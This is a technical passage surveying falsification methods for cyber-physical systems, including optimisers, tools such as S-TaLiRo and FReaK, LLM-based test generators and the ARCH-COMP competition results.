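CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a similar method that samples from a normal distribution and also learns its shape. In ten dimensions it typically draws about ten inputs per iteration. It ranks them by score, moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones, and stretches the distribution along directions that have recently brought improvement. If more throttle helps only when the brake is released at the same time, the distribution becomes long and thin in that diagonal direction. The method works best when the scores around the centre form a single valley, even a narrow, tilted one. Because it uses only ranks, multiplying every score by 1,000 changes nothing, but on a plateau all the inputs tie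 and the ranking gives no direction. *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements* (Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos) counts CMA-ES among the methods that use few simulations but often get trapped in a poor region.

Bayesian optimisation spends more computation on choosing each input, which makes sense when a simulation takes minutes or hours. It fits a Gaussian process to all the runs so far. This is a statistical model that treats the scores of nearby inputs as correlated, and it gives every untried input $x$ a predicted score $\hat f(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$. A common rule for choosing the next input is to maximise the expected improvement over the best score so far, $y^*$:

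$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \big(y^*-\hat f(x)\big)\,\Phi(z) + s(x)\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y^*-\hat f(x)}{s(x)}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 0.4. One input is close to earlier runs and has a predicted score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another is far from them and has a predicted score of 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The expected improvement is about 0.001 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the program simulates the second, even though its predicted score is much worse.

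The weakness of Bayesian optimization is that it assumes a smooth score. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, note that the standard method has trouble learning anything credible from a score that jumps or is constant over large regions. They also put the practical limit of one common variant at about ten dimensions, which the transmission example already reaches. Another variant, which fits its model only in a small region around the best input so far, clearly improved their results on the hard benchmarks.

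Ramezani and colleagues also let the user mark parts of the box where violations seem likely, which helped most when the simulation budget was small. The obvious candidates are the corners, where every number is at one end of its range. SNOBFIT, a model-based method that often tries extreme values when the score does not show where to search, did best in an earlier comparison of four optimisers. The transmission example has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ corners, so a program could try them all within the competition's budget of 1,500 simulations. The corner with full throttle and no brake violates AT1.

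### The tools

S-TaLiRo is a toolbox for Matlab, the engineering software that includes Simulink. The user supplies a Simulink model, the allowed initial conditions and input ranges, and a requirement in metric temporal logic. The optimiser proposes inputs, Simulink runs the model on them, and TaLiRo scores the results. The first version offered simulated annealing and ant colony optimisation, and later versions added other optimisers, including the cross-entropy method.

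Annapureddy and colleagues demonstrated S-TaLiRo on a model of ten rooms that share four heaters. The search chose a starting temperature between 17 and 18 for each room and four control points for an input signal, 14 numbers in all. It found a run in which the temperature fell below the required minimum, with a robustness of −0.429. The tool returns the counterexample, which the user can examine in Simulink.

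Like S-TaLiRo, Breach runs in Matlab and needs a model, input ranges and a formula. Breach computes the score of an STL predicate directly from its inequality, whereas S-TaLiRo solves small optimisation problems to find the distances that metric temporal logic uses. Breach originally searched with the Nelder–Mead method, which in ten dimensions keeps eleven inputs and repeatedly replaces the worst with a point on the opposite side of the others. Nelder–Mead is a local method, so the result depends heavily on where it starts. *Validating Industrial Requirements* describes a use of Breach in the car industry, in which a program translates engineers' standard requirement patterns into STL and Breach checks them on a model of the component.

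*PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) moved the S-TaLiRo design to Python and made each part replaceable. The user passes a requirement, a system, an optimiser and a set of options, such as input ranges and the simulation budget, to one function. The system can be any function that accepts inputs and returns a trajectory, so it may call Simulink, another simulator or physical hardware. Thibeault and colleagues connected the tool to PX4, an autopilot for small drones, and tested whether the drone stayed out of forbidden zones. The first release included uniform random sampling and two optimisers from a standard Python library. The tool returns every input it tried with its score, and the user can have it stop at the first violation or continue looking for a worse one.

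### Guided search against random sampling

In 2011, Abbas and colleagues compared simulated annealing with uniform random sampling. They ran each method 100 times per problem, with up to 1,000 simulations per run. The problems used the transmission model and a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit used to convert analogue signals to digital ones. The table gives the number of runs that found a violation.

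| Problem | Simulated annealing | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, easy requirement | 97 | 100 |
| Transmission, harder requirement | 51 | 0 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.45 | 84 | 81 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.40 | 58 | 40 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.35 | 21 | 1 |

The modulator rows are the most informative because only the input range changes between them. As the range narrows, violations become harder to find and the advantage of guided search grows. On the easy transmission requirement, annealing did slightly worse than random sampling because a few runs, made without restarts, got trapped in local minima. Neither method found a violation of either of two further transmission requirements. Abbas and colleagues recommend random sampling early in a design, when errors are plentiful, and guided search once the easy ones are gone.

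Guidance helps only if the score reflects progress toward a violation. In *Using S-TaLiRo on Industrial Size Automotive Models*, Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015) searched a detailed engine model for a drive on which the car shifts into first gear and leaves it again within three seconds. They used 34 numbers to describe the throttle, the brake and the slope of the road over 100 seconds. With a score based only on continuous signals such as speed, simulated annealing did no better than random sampling. They then scored each run by how many gear changes separated it from a violation and how close the car was to making the next one. With that score, S-TaLiRo took 51 simulations to find a counterexample, in which the car stayed in first gear for 2.81 seconds. But to compute the score, they had to approximate the controller's gear-change conditions, so the test was no longer purely black-box.

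### Changing the input during a run

S-TaLiRo and Breach fix the whole input signal before a run starts. If the first 30 seconds bring the system close to a violation and the last 20 move it away, a new attempt still starts from second 0. *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems* (Dreossi, Dang and colleagues, 2015) avoids this with Rrt-Rex, a tool that adapts rapidly exploring random trees (RRTs) from robot motion planning. The tree's root is the initial state, and every other node is a state reached in a simulation.

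1. The program picks a target state, favouring parts of the state space that the tree has covered poorly.
2. Among the nodes nearest the target, it selects the one with the lowest estimated robustness.
3. It resets the simulator to that node's state, chooses an input and simulates a short step, for example one second.
4. It adds the resulting state to the tree and estimates the robustness of the path that leads there.

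The program needs the estimate because the path may be too short to show whether the requirement holds. Like the online monitors described earlier, the program computes the best robustness that the finished run could still achieve. If that value is negative, it proves a violation. Otherwise, the program assumes that the last values persist and uses the result only to guide the search.

To measure coverage, Dreossi and colleagues compare the share of visited states inside a box $J$, anchored at one corner of the state space $B$, with the share of the volume that the box takes up:

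$$D^* = \sup_J \left|\frac{\text{states in } J}{\text{all visited states}} - \frac{\mathrm{vol}(J)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}\right|, \qquad \text{coverage} = 1 - D^*$$

If every visited state has a speed in the lower half of the speed range, that half of the state space contains all the visited states but only 50 per cent of the volume, so coverage is at most 0.5. The program estimates coverage because nobody has an efficient way to compute it exactly.

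Rrt-Rex had mixed results against S-TaLiRo. One test system samples its input every second, and its output rises by one if the input is positive and falls by one if it is negative. Violating the requirement takes a long series of mostly positive inputs, which Rrt-Rex's search tree can build step by step. Both tools succeeded on 50-second runs, but only Rrt-Rex succeeded on 200- and 500-second runs. On a fuel controller, Rrt-Rex violated two limits on the air-to-fuel ratio that S-TaLiRo could not. A third requirement concerned the average error at exactly second 50, so partial runs gave the tree little information to guide its search. S-TaLiRo violated this requirement in about ten simulations, while Rrt-Rex failed to. S-TaLiRo was also faster on two of three requirements for an industrial diesel-engine model. Rrt-Rex also requires more from the simulator than S-TaLiRo does, because it must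 observe the full state and restart from any point, which is rarely possible with physical hardware.

Both tools failed on a model with eight inputs, each ranging from 0 to 100, in which a violation requires four inputs above 90 and the other four below 10 at the same moment. A random setting meets that condition with a probability of $10^{-8}$. But holding each input at its minimum or maximum gives only 256 combinations, one of which meets the condition.

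### Several requirements in one search

A system usually has many requirements. According to *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification* (2022), the standard approaches are to falsify them one by one or to join them with "and". Separate searches multiply the number of simulations, while a joint search has the masking problem described earlier.

Mathesen and colleagues avoid the masking with minBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation. Computing every requirement's margin takes almost no computation once a simulation has finished, so minBO fits a separate Gaussian process to each requirement. It uses each one to find the input with the largest expected improvement over the lowest margin seen so far on any requirement. In each iteration, it simulates only the input with the largest expected improvement overall. The extra computation grows in proportion to the number of requirements.

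minBO was tested on the F-16 with three requirements: the aircraft doesn't crash, the autopilot eventually switches off, and the aircraft is at a specified roll and pitch when the autopilot switches off. Angles give far smaller margins than altitude, so the joint score doesn't show how close the aircraft comes to the ground. With up to 300 simulations per attempt, minBO found a violation in all 50 attempts, after 16 simulations on average. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation found one in 38 of 50 attempts, after 24 simulations on average.

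On the transmission's joint version of AT6a, AT6b and AT6c, the two methods did about equally well, with 48 and 49 successes out of 50. Mathesen and colleagues attribute this to the three margins already being on the same scale. minBO also cannot remove all masking, because it separates only the requirements joined by the outer "and". Within each of the three, the engine speed can still mask the road speed, as it does in AT6a alone.

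## Surrogate models, learned policies and language models as search engines

Bayesian optimisation fits a model to earlier runs, but that model predicts only an input's score. Other tools make more use of each simulation. Some fit a surrogate model, an approximation of the system that is faster to simulate, and search that instead. Others train a policy that chooses the input while the simulation runs, or prompt a language model to suggest the next test.

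### Fit, search, check, refit

Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, built ARIsTEO for simulators that are too slow to run hundreds of times. Their main case is a satellite model from the company LuxSpace, which takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours. The inputs are the temperatures of four components, with 16 control points each, and the satellite must never point more than 2 degrees away from its target. ARIsTEO works in a loop:

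1. It runs the original simulator once and records the inputs and outputs.
2. It fits a surrogate to the recording.
3. It runs S-TaLiRo on the surrogate until it finds an input that violates the requirement.
4. It runs that input on the original simulator. If the requirement fails there too, the search ends with a counterexample.
5. If not, the violation was spurious. ARIsTEO adds the new recording to its data, refits the surrogate and returns to step 3.

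One run is enough to start because a simulated day of the satellite contains about 2.8 million samples. The surrogate can be very simple. For a system with one input $u$ and one output $y$, the version in the yearly competition uses

$$y(t) = a_1\,y(t-1) + a_2\,y(t-2) + b_1\,u(t-2) + b_2\,u(t-3) + e(t)$$

where $t$ counts samples and $e$ is noise. Fitting means choosing the four coefficients that minimise the squared error. The user has to choose the form of the equation beforehand.

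ARIsTEO found violations of all three satellite requirements, in about four hours each on average, while S-TaLiRo alone found none in four hours. But four hours is only enough for two full simulations of the satellite, so no ordinary search could have made progress. Repeating the experiments on the satellite would have taken around 50 years, so the more general comparison used five small public models. On these, ARIsTEO found 24 per cent more violations than S-TaLiRo on average, but the gain varied between models. On the transmission model, ARIsTEO succeeded in 85 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the budget, against 4 to 13 per cent for S-TaLiRo. On two smart-home models, neither tool succeeded in more than 13 per cent of attempts.

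The check in step 4 prevents a bad surrogate from producing a false counterexample, but the surrogate can still cause the search to miss a real one. If it wrongly predicts safe behaviour in some part of the input space, the search is unlikely to propose inputs there, and the loop may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

### Trees, linear models and automata

The choice of surrogate determines how a tool can search it. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, offer two surrogates in their tool FlexiFal. One is a decision tree that predicts robustness from the input numbers. The tree sorts past runs by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first throttle value is above 90, until each group contains runs with similar robustness. FlexiFal picks a group whose average robustness is negative or, if there is none, the group whose average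 is closest to zero. The answers that lead to that group define a box in the input space. FlexiFal simulates random inputs from the box, adds the results to its data and builds a new tree.

An engineer can read the box as a rough explanation of the failure, for example "high early throttle and little early brake". The method is less suited to violations that depend on a combination of inputs, such as a sum, because each question concerns a single number. For the competition, FlexiFal's developers chose the number of initial runs and the number of runs per box by trial and error, aiming for the smallest values that still worked. The reported simulation counts presumably leave out these tuning runs, so they may understate the total number of simulations used.

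FlexiFal's other surrogate is a neural network that predicts the system's state at any time, so Kundu and colleagues can use existing software for attacking or verifying neural networks. The network takes far more data to train. The one for the transmission needed 10 million data points and four hours of training. After a spurious violation, the program excludes only that input and searches the same network again, so the next candidate may be very close to the last one.

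FReaK uses a linear surrogate. It starts from a list of observables $g(x)$, which are functions of the state such as the speed or its square, and fits matrices $A$ and $B$ so that

$$g(x_{k+1}) \approx A\,g(x_k) + B\,u_k$$

The mathematics comes from Koopman operator theory, which describes nonlinear systems by linear equations for such observables. Linearity makes the search much easier. FReaK computes the range of states the surrogate can reach, and an optimiser for linear problems with yes-or-no variables then finds the surrogate's least robust trajectory. The fit is usually inexact, since a nonlinear system may need infinitely many observables. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, add that linear fits struggle with systems that have several resting points or repeating cycles. Still, combining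 a rough model with an exact search has worked very well in practice. FReaK was the best 2025 competition tool on 20 of the 21 requirements in Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison.

Waga's FalCAuN, introduced in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020), uses test runs to learn a Mealy machine, a finite automaton that gives the next state and output for each state and input. For the transmission, it allows only throttle values of 0, 50 and 100 and brake values of 0 and 325, with a new choice every two seconds. It also divides the outputs into a few ranges, using the constants in the requirement as boundaries. A model checker, which examines every path through the machine, then looks for a violation to try on the simulator. FalCAuN can reuse the same machine for several requirements.

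The drawback is coarseness. If a required event happens only between two control points, FalCAuN may record a violation where there is none. Khandait and colleagues report that the competition's validator rejected some of FalCAuN's counterexamples for this kind of reason.

### Gradients through the controller and the surrogate

If the tester can look inside a neural controller, each run can also show which way to change the input. A small change in the input changes the state, which changes the network's output, which changes the next state. Multiplying the derivatives along this chain gives the slope of the score. This is called gray-box search because it uses some of the system's internals. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) presented a method that combined gradients with random search and outperformed simulated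 annealing. The competition's steam condenser, with its recurrent network, comes from their work.

A tester without access to the internals can take gradients through a surrogate instead. Kötz and colleagues do this with a neural ODE, a differential equation in which a network supplies the unknown part:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_{\text{known}}(x,u,t) + f_\theta(x,u,t)$$

Engineers can put known physics into the first term, though the experiments left it at zero. After training the network $f_\theta$, the program looks for a short formula that approximates it, using arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines. The formula's exact derivatives are quick to compute. The program then treats falsification as an optimal-control problem, looking for the input that minimises a smoothed robustness while the states obey the formula. With a time step of 0.2 seconds, a 40-second run has about 200 free input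 values, too many for most of the black-box methods described earlier.

On the levitating magnet with a neural controller, the method violated the settling requirement in all ten attempts, after three simulations on average. It also violated a variant with a looser tolerance, which is harder to violate, in all ten attempts. That took 2.4 simulations on average, while FReaK had needed 30.9. However, Kötz and colleagues allowed inputs that the competition forbids. The requirement gives the magnet about two seconds to settle, and the competition requires at least three seconds between jumps in the target position, or limits the input to three constant segments. Kötz and colleagues let the target change at every time step, and their counterexamples move it again before the magnet can settle. The results show that the surrogate is accurate enough to find counterexamples, but they are poor evidence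 that the method beats the other tools. The method also doesn't yet handle systems that switch between modes, such as a car changing gear.

### A policy that chooses the input step by step

CRLFal, from the same group as FlexiFal, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. One network, the actor, receives the system's current outputs and selects the next input value, which the simulator applies for one step. A monitor then computes the causation score of the partial trajectory, and the actor receives a reward that reflects how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the total future reward of an input, and these estimates guide the actor's training.

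This gives much more feedback per simulation. In the benchmark with five cars, the input can change every five seconds for 100 seconds, so one run yields 20 rewards, while a conventional search gets a single score. CRLFal's budget of 100 simulations provides up to 2,000 training steps. That is very little for reinforcement learning, but CRLFal still violated the speed limit AT1 in all ten competition trials.

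The rewards can also come too late to help. If the mistake that causes a crash happens 30 seconds before the score starts to fall, the critic has to learn the connection between the two from few examples. The policy is trained for a single requirement, so testing a different one requires new rewards.

### What LLM-Falsifier puts in the prompt

LLM-Falsifier is the tool that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built around OpenAI's language models. It asks the model for one input at a time, simulates it and adds the result to the next prompt, which holds the ten most recent attempts. They compared four versions of the prompt, each adding something to the one before:

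- MP1 lists the inputs by number and gives only the scores of earlier attempts.
- MP2 adds the STL formula and the signal names, so that "dimension 1" becomes the throttle level at time 0.
- MP3 adds the output values at the control points, such as a speed of 82.5 after 8.3 seconds.
- MP4 adds the critical time and the output values at that moment, for example a speed of 119.6 at second 20.

Computing the critical time takes care when a formula nests one time window inside another. Suppose that, for every moment in the first ten seconds, a signal must be positive at some point one to three seconds later. The worst starting moment might be second 2, with the signal value that sets the score coming at second 3. MP4 reports second 3, because changing the signal there changes the score.

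The comparison of prompts used a small model, gpt-5-nano, with up to 100 simulations per attempt. The table gives the average number of simulations in successful attempts, with the number of successes out of ten in brackets.

| Requirement | MP1 | MP2 | MP3 | MP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 (10) | 1.4 (10) | 1.2 (10) |
| AT6a: speed limit while the engine turns slowly | 42.6 (7) | 33.9 (9) | 15.3 (10) | 9.7 (10) |
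| CC3: gaps between five cars | 14.7 (10) | 1.0 (10) | 1.0 (10) | 1.0 (10) |
| CC5: gaps, with more deeply nested time windows | 12.0 (10) | 59.0 (5) | 49.5 (4) | 29.0 (7) |
| NNx: how the magnet settles in three seconds | 1.0 (10) | 1.0 (10) | 1.0 (10) | 1.0 (10) |
| AT51: staying in first gear | none | none | none | none |

The names and the formula accounted for most of the improvement on AT1 and CC3. On AT6a, the output values and the critical time helped more, perhaps because the search has to balance engine speed against road speed and the single score reflects only one of them. The extra information made the results worse on CC5. The model may have acted on a misreading of the formula, which it couldn't do when given only numbers.

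For the main comparison, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used the larger gpt-5-mini with the full prompt. They ranked tools by how often they succeeded and then by the average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier took 14 of the 21 first places, including two ties with FReaK. It could run at most 100 simulations per attempt, while the other tools could run 1,500. LLM-Falsifier's first simulation found a violation in every attempt on AT1, AT2 (a limit on engine speed), CC1, CC2, NNx and the F-16's ground-collision requirement.

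It never violated four of the requirements: AT51, AT54, the harder magnet variant and the steam condenser. The gear requirements have the flat scores described earlier, and the prompt doesn't explain how engine speed determines the gear. Model size also mattered on the five-car requirement CCx, where gpt-5-mini succeeded in all ten attempts and gpt-5-nano in one. These models date from 2025, so the failures don't establish limits of language models in general.

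GLLMPro, the language-model tool in the 2026 competition, prompts GPT-5 for up to eight inputs at once. This reduces the number of calls, but GPT-5 can't use the results of earlier inputs in a batch to choose later ones. Before simulation, a guard discards any proposal that is malformed, out of range or identical to an earlier one, and discarded proposals don't count towards the budget. GPT-5 also outputs a short reason for each proposal and a list of the earlier tests it builds on, so an engineer can see afterwards whether the search was exploring or refining.

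### Why the first guess works

The obvious explanation is that the model has learned what a throttle does. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues examined the written reasoning of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on AT1 and found the line "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." They caution that this doesn't show how the OpenAI model behind their main results reached its answers. The jump from MP1 to MP2 supports the explanation, but MP2 adds both the names and the formula, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

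In ATheNA, by contrast, a person supplies the knowledge by writing a score, which the tool averages with robustness. For AT1, that score rewards high throttle in the first 17 seconds and low brake in the first 25, the same strategy the language model infers from the names. Formica, Fan and Menghi found in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) that the combination outperformed either score alone. But in the 2026 competition, ATheNA did not falsify AT1 in any of its ten trials.

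Knowing about throttles isn't enough, because AT1 fails only when the early throttle is almost exactly 100. Simulated annealing rarely lands there, whereas a language model writes "100". FalCAuN, which can choose only 0, 50 or 100, also violated AT1 in every trial. Setting each input to its minimum or maximum at random should work too. With such inputs, only six of the ten numbers affect the first 20 seconds, so at least one combination in 64 violates AT1. Uniform random sampling, the paper's baseline, almost never produces these values, so comparing against it makes the language model's first guess look more remarkable than it is.

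The NNx results suggest the same conclusion. With MP1, the model was given neither names nor a formula, yet its first guess succeeded every time, while uniform sampling found nothing in ten attempts. Knowledge of magnets would not explain this success, but a preference for round, equal or extreme values would.

The language model may also have seen the benchmarks in training. The transmission model has been public since 2015, and *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024) printed the formulas along with ATheNA's hints, which nearly give the answers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and they didn't test the tool with renamed signals. GLLMPro's prompts also kept the original names. Some evidence does point against simple recall, since LLM-Falsifier never violated AT51 even though the published hints include throttle settings for it.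 The answer for AT1 is also easy to work out without having seen it.

A better test would keep the formula but replace "throttle" and "speed" first with neutral labels and then with misleading ones, and repeat both versions on an unpublished system. If performance dropped only with the misleading labels, the names would matter less than the paper suggests. The competition's synthetic benchmarks provide part of this test, since a program generated them and their signals have no physical meaning.

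The answer matters most for slow simulators, where a language model would be worth the time it takes. With gpt-5-mini, each round on the transmission took about 82 seconds, which is far too slow for a simulator that finishes quickly but negligible next to the satellite's 84 minutes. A slow industrial model is unlikely to be in the language model's training data, and its signals may have names that mean nothing outside the company.

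## Results of the yearly falsification competition

Most of the benchmarks mentioned so far come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test or verify systems combining software with physical processes. It has had a falsification category since 2017. Eight tools took part in 2026: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, GLLMPro and PSY-TaLiRo. FReaK, which did very well in 2024 and 2025, did not enter.

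### The rules

Each team runs ten trials per requirement on its own computers, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. It reports how many trials found a violation and how many simulations those trials took, and submits the violating inputs for checking.

The competition has two rules for input signals. Under the free rule, a team may use any signals within the allowed ranges, including signals that jump. The organisers ask only that the choice be "reasonable" and not rely on knowledge of the solution. Under the fixed rule, every team uses the same format, usually constant segments of equal length. For example, the transmission's throttle and brake may change every five seconds, while the levitating magnet's target position has exactly three segments, so a search on the magnet covers only three numbers.

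The input rule can affect the results more than the choice of tool. Under the free rule, uniform random sampling violated the first-gear requirement AT51 in only one trial out of ten, after 923 simulations. Under the fixed rule, it violated AT51 in all ten trials, after 20.5 simulations on average, probably because sudden changes in throttle make the car shift gear. PSY-TaLiRo draws smooth curves under the free rule and did not violate AT51 in any trial, but with constant segments it needed only about ten simulations.

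### The benchmarks

The 2026 edition had 30 requirements on 12 models. The models are the six systems in the earlier table, a fuel controller that has to keep an engine's mixture of air and fuel close to its target, and five synthetic models. Only the magnet, the steam condenser and the synthetic models have learned parts.

The magnet's settling requirement, called NN, allows an error of $0.005 + 0.03\,|\text{Ref}|$, where $\text{Ref}$ is the target position and ranges from 1 to 3. For a target position of 2, the limit is 0.065. The looser variant mentioned earlier replaces 0.03 with 0.04.

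The condenser requirement, SC, is that the pressure stays within a narrow band for the last five seconds. The search controls the steam flow. Yaghoubi and Fainekos built the system from a condenser model with five state variables and a recurrent network with six. A recurrent network keeps an internal memory, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

### Success rates against random sampling

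The table shows the fixed-rule results from the 2026 report by Khandait and colleagues. Each entry is the average number of simulations, with the number of successful trials out of ten in brackets. A dash means the report gives no result. FalCAuN is missing because it entered only under the free rule.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | FlexiFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | PSY-TaLiRo |
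|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2: engine speed below 4750 for 10 seconds | 18.8 (10) | 22.2 (10) | 83.4 (10) | 20.7 (10) | 64.0 (10) | 52.4 (7) | 1.0 (10) | 13.7 (10) |
| AT6b: road speed below 50 for 8 seconds if the engine turns slowly | 472.2 (10) | 981.8 (4) | 293.6 (9) | 53.3 (10) | 265.0 (10) | 252.4 (10) | 316.7 (9) | 782.2 (6) |
| CC5: gaps between cars, with nested time windows | 37.4 (10) | 33.4 (10) | 91.9 (10) | 4.5 (10) | 450.0 (10) | 52.2 (10) | 250.9 (7) | 32.2 (10) |
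| CCx: all four gaps above 7.5 for 50 seconds | 396.7 (6) | 231.4 (8) | 46.7 (3) | 39.8 (10) | 1,100.0 (10) | 102.3 (10) | – | 244.2 (10) |
| NN: magnet with neural controller | 277.2 (10) | 129.2 (10) | 52.9 (10) | – | – | 126.6 (10) | 158.2 (10) | 75.9 (10) |
| SC: condenser with recurrent network | – | none | none | – | – | none | – | none |

AT2 is an easy requirement to falsify. Random sampling finds a violation in about 19 simulations on average, and most of the tools do no better. With only ten trials, that average has a standard error of about 6, so the results for ARIsTEO, CRLFal and PSY-TaLiRo are indistinguishable from it. Only GLLMPro is clearly faster. PSY-TaLiRo also samples 100 points in every search before its optimiser starts, so its average of 13.7 simulations does not measure the optimiser's performance.

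Many of the benchmarks are easy to falsify by random sampling. The report gives a random baseline for 22 requirements under the fixed rule. On ten of them, random sampling succeeded in every trial and took fewer than 75 simulations on average. Solving one of these ten in 30 simulations therefore does not show that a tool's guidance works.

Guidance made a clearer difference on AT6b and CCx. CRLFal, which receives a reward at every step of a run, violated both requirements in all ten trials with about a tenth of the simulations that random sampling needed. However, ARIsTEO and PSY-TaLiRo succeeded less often than random sampling on AT6b. GLLMPro was less consistent than CRLFal. Its first guess always worked on AT2, but on CC5 it failed in three trials and was much slower than random sampling in the others.

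The averages can mislead because they leave out failed trials. On CCx, ATheNA averaged 46.7 simulations and random sampling 396.7, but ATheNA failed in seven trials. If each failed trial used all 1,500 simulations, ATheNA used about 3,550 simulations per counterexample, against about 1,400 for random sampling. PSY-TaLiRo's averages, however, seem to include failed trials. On CC4, another five-car requirement, it has one success, an average of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500. These numbers fit one success after 373 simulations and nine failures counted as 1,500 each. Its average of 782.2 on AT6b therefore probably includes four failures, which makes it look slower than the other tools.

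On NN, every tool that entered beat random sampling under the fixed rule. Under the free rule, random sampling averaged 38.6 simulations and beat the other methods that succeeded in all ten trials: ForeSee (72.9), ATheNA (198.3) and PSY-TaLiRo (366.9). ARIsTEO averaged 25.0 but succeeded in only three trials. The network and the requirement are the same under both rules, so these results are weak evidence about which tool is best at testing learned controllers.

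### The condenser that nobody broke in 2026

ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, ForeSee and PSY-TaLiRo reported results for SC in 2026, but none found a violation under either rule. ATheNA's handwritten score, which rewards large swings in the steam flow during the last few seconds, did not help.

The steam condenser (SC) can violate its requirement, though. In the 2024 report by Khandait and colleagues, FReaK found a violation in all ten trials under the free rule, after 45.1 simulations on average, and the organisers' check confirmed the violations. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figures, so FReaK's team may have resubmitted its earlier results. No other tool that tried SC in those two years found a violation.

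Yaghoubi and Fainekos had already found violations in 2018, in the paper that introduced the condenser. They gave each method 50 attempts of up to 60 seconds. Random sampling and simulated annealing never found a violation, even with about 600 simulations per attempt. When they added their gradient search, both methods found one in every attempt, after an average of 87 simulations for random sampling and 62 for simulated annealing.

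Their results suggest that SC is so hard because a search without gradients has to find a very particular signal, and the score gives it little help in doing so. With a constant steam flow, the pressure stays within its band by a margin of about 0.2. Starting from three different constant flows, the gradient search reduced this margin to about 0.0003 or less but never below zero. It found violations only when random sampling or annealing supplied better starting points, and even then the average violation was less than 0.002, in a band 0.5 wide.

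All known violations of SC use freely shaped signals. The fixed rule divides the 35 seconds into 20 constant segments, and none of the three reports lists a violation in that format. Perhaps no such signal violates SC.

### Benchmarks generated to be difficult

The competition added five synthetic benchmarks, SB1 to SB5, in 2025 because the field had too few test problems. The program FalBenchGen generates traces that satisfy a chosen STL formula and trains a recurrent network to reproduce them. This network is the whole system under test. According to Kundu and colleagues, the purpose is to test the strength of falsification methods.

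These models have one or two inputs between 0 and 1, and each run lasts 24 seconds. Inputs can change only every six seconds, so each input is defined by four numbers. That makes at most eight numbers to search over, compared with 40 for the five cars, so the size of the search space doesn't explain the difficulty.

Nobody has violated SB2. It requires that at every moment in the first 18 seconds, the output $b$ is either above 90 or falls below 50 within the next six seconds. To violate it, a search has to get $b$ to 90 or lower and then keep it from dropping below 50 for six seconds. ARIsTEO, ATheNA and ForeSee all failed to do this in both 2025 and 2026. Unlike SC, SB2 has no known counterexample from an earlier year.

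The tools' results differ more on the other synthetic models than on most of the older benchmarks. On SB5, ATheNA and CRLFal succeeded in all ten trials, ForeSee in four and ARIsTEO in none. CRLFal took only nine simulations on average. But the report gives no random baseline for the synthetic models, so it's unclear how much of this success comes from guiding the search.

### Checking the counterexamples

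*ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* describes the first edition with independent checks of the submitted inputs. The checks uncovered several issues. The checking program now tests whether each input stays within the allowed ranges, whether it violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness has the right sign. Nobody repeats the searches, so the simulation counts depend on the teams' own records.

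Some disagreements came from FalCAuN's coarse time steps, described earlier, and another came from rounding. In one mode of the fuel controller, the throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO submitted inputs just under this limit, but the file format kept only a few digits, which rounded the inputs to exactly 61.2. The checking program correctly rejected the rounded values, although the inputs ARIsTEO had simulated were valid.

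The organisers never explained a third disagreement, which affects the magnet. In 2025 the checking program classified several of ARIsTEO's and ATheNA's inputs as not causing a failure, but manual inspection found that they did. The program's author was no longer taking part, and the organisers had no time to debug it. They counted the results as correct that year and left them marked as unconfirmed in 2026. The program confirmed ForeSee's, GLLMPro's and PSY-TaLiRo's violations of the same requirement. It could not check the F-16 or the synthetic models in 2026.

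### Why there is no winner

Khandait and colleagues conclude that no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others, and they decline to name a winner. One reason is that some teams tuned their tools to each problem. For example, ATheNA's team wrote scores by hand, and FlexiFal's team chose settings by trial and error. Many teams also entered only some of the requirements or only one of the input rules.

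Tools also apply the simulation budget differently. PSY-TaLiRo shares 1,500 simulations among all the requirements on a model (ten for the transmission), while other tools may use 1,500 on each. The 2025 report lists averages of 4,000 to 7,000 simulations for FlexiFal on three synthetic models, well over the limit. In 2024, an earlier version of FlexiFal, NNFal, averaged only 1.22 simulations for one requirement on the five-car model, but this count left out the simulations used to train its surrogate. Kundu and colleagues later reported a training set of 33.3 million data points for that model.

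Computing time would be another useful comparison, since some tools spend much longer than others choosing each input. The organisers used to publish the share of time that each tool spent on simulation, but stopped in 2024 after discovering that the teams calculated it differently. The teams also use different computers and versions of Matlab.

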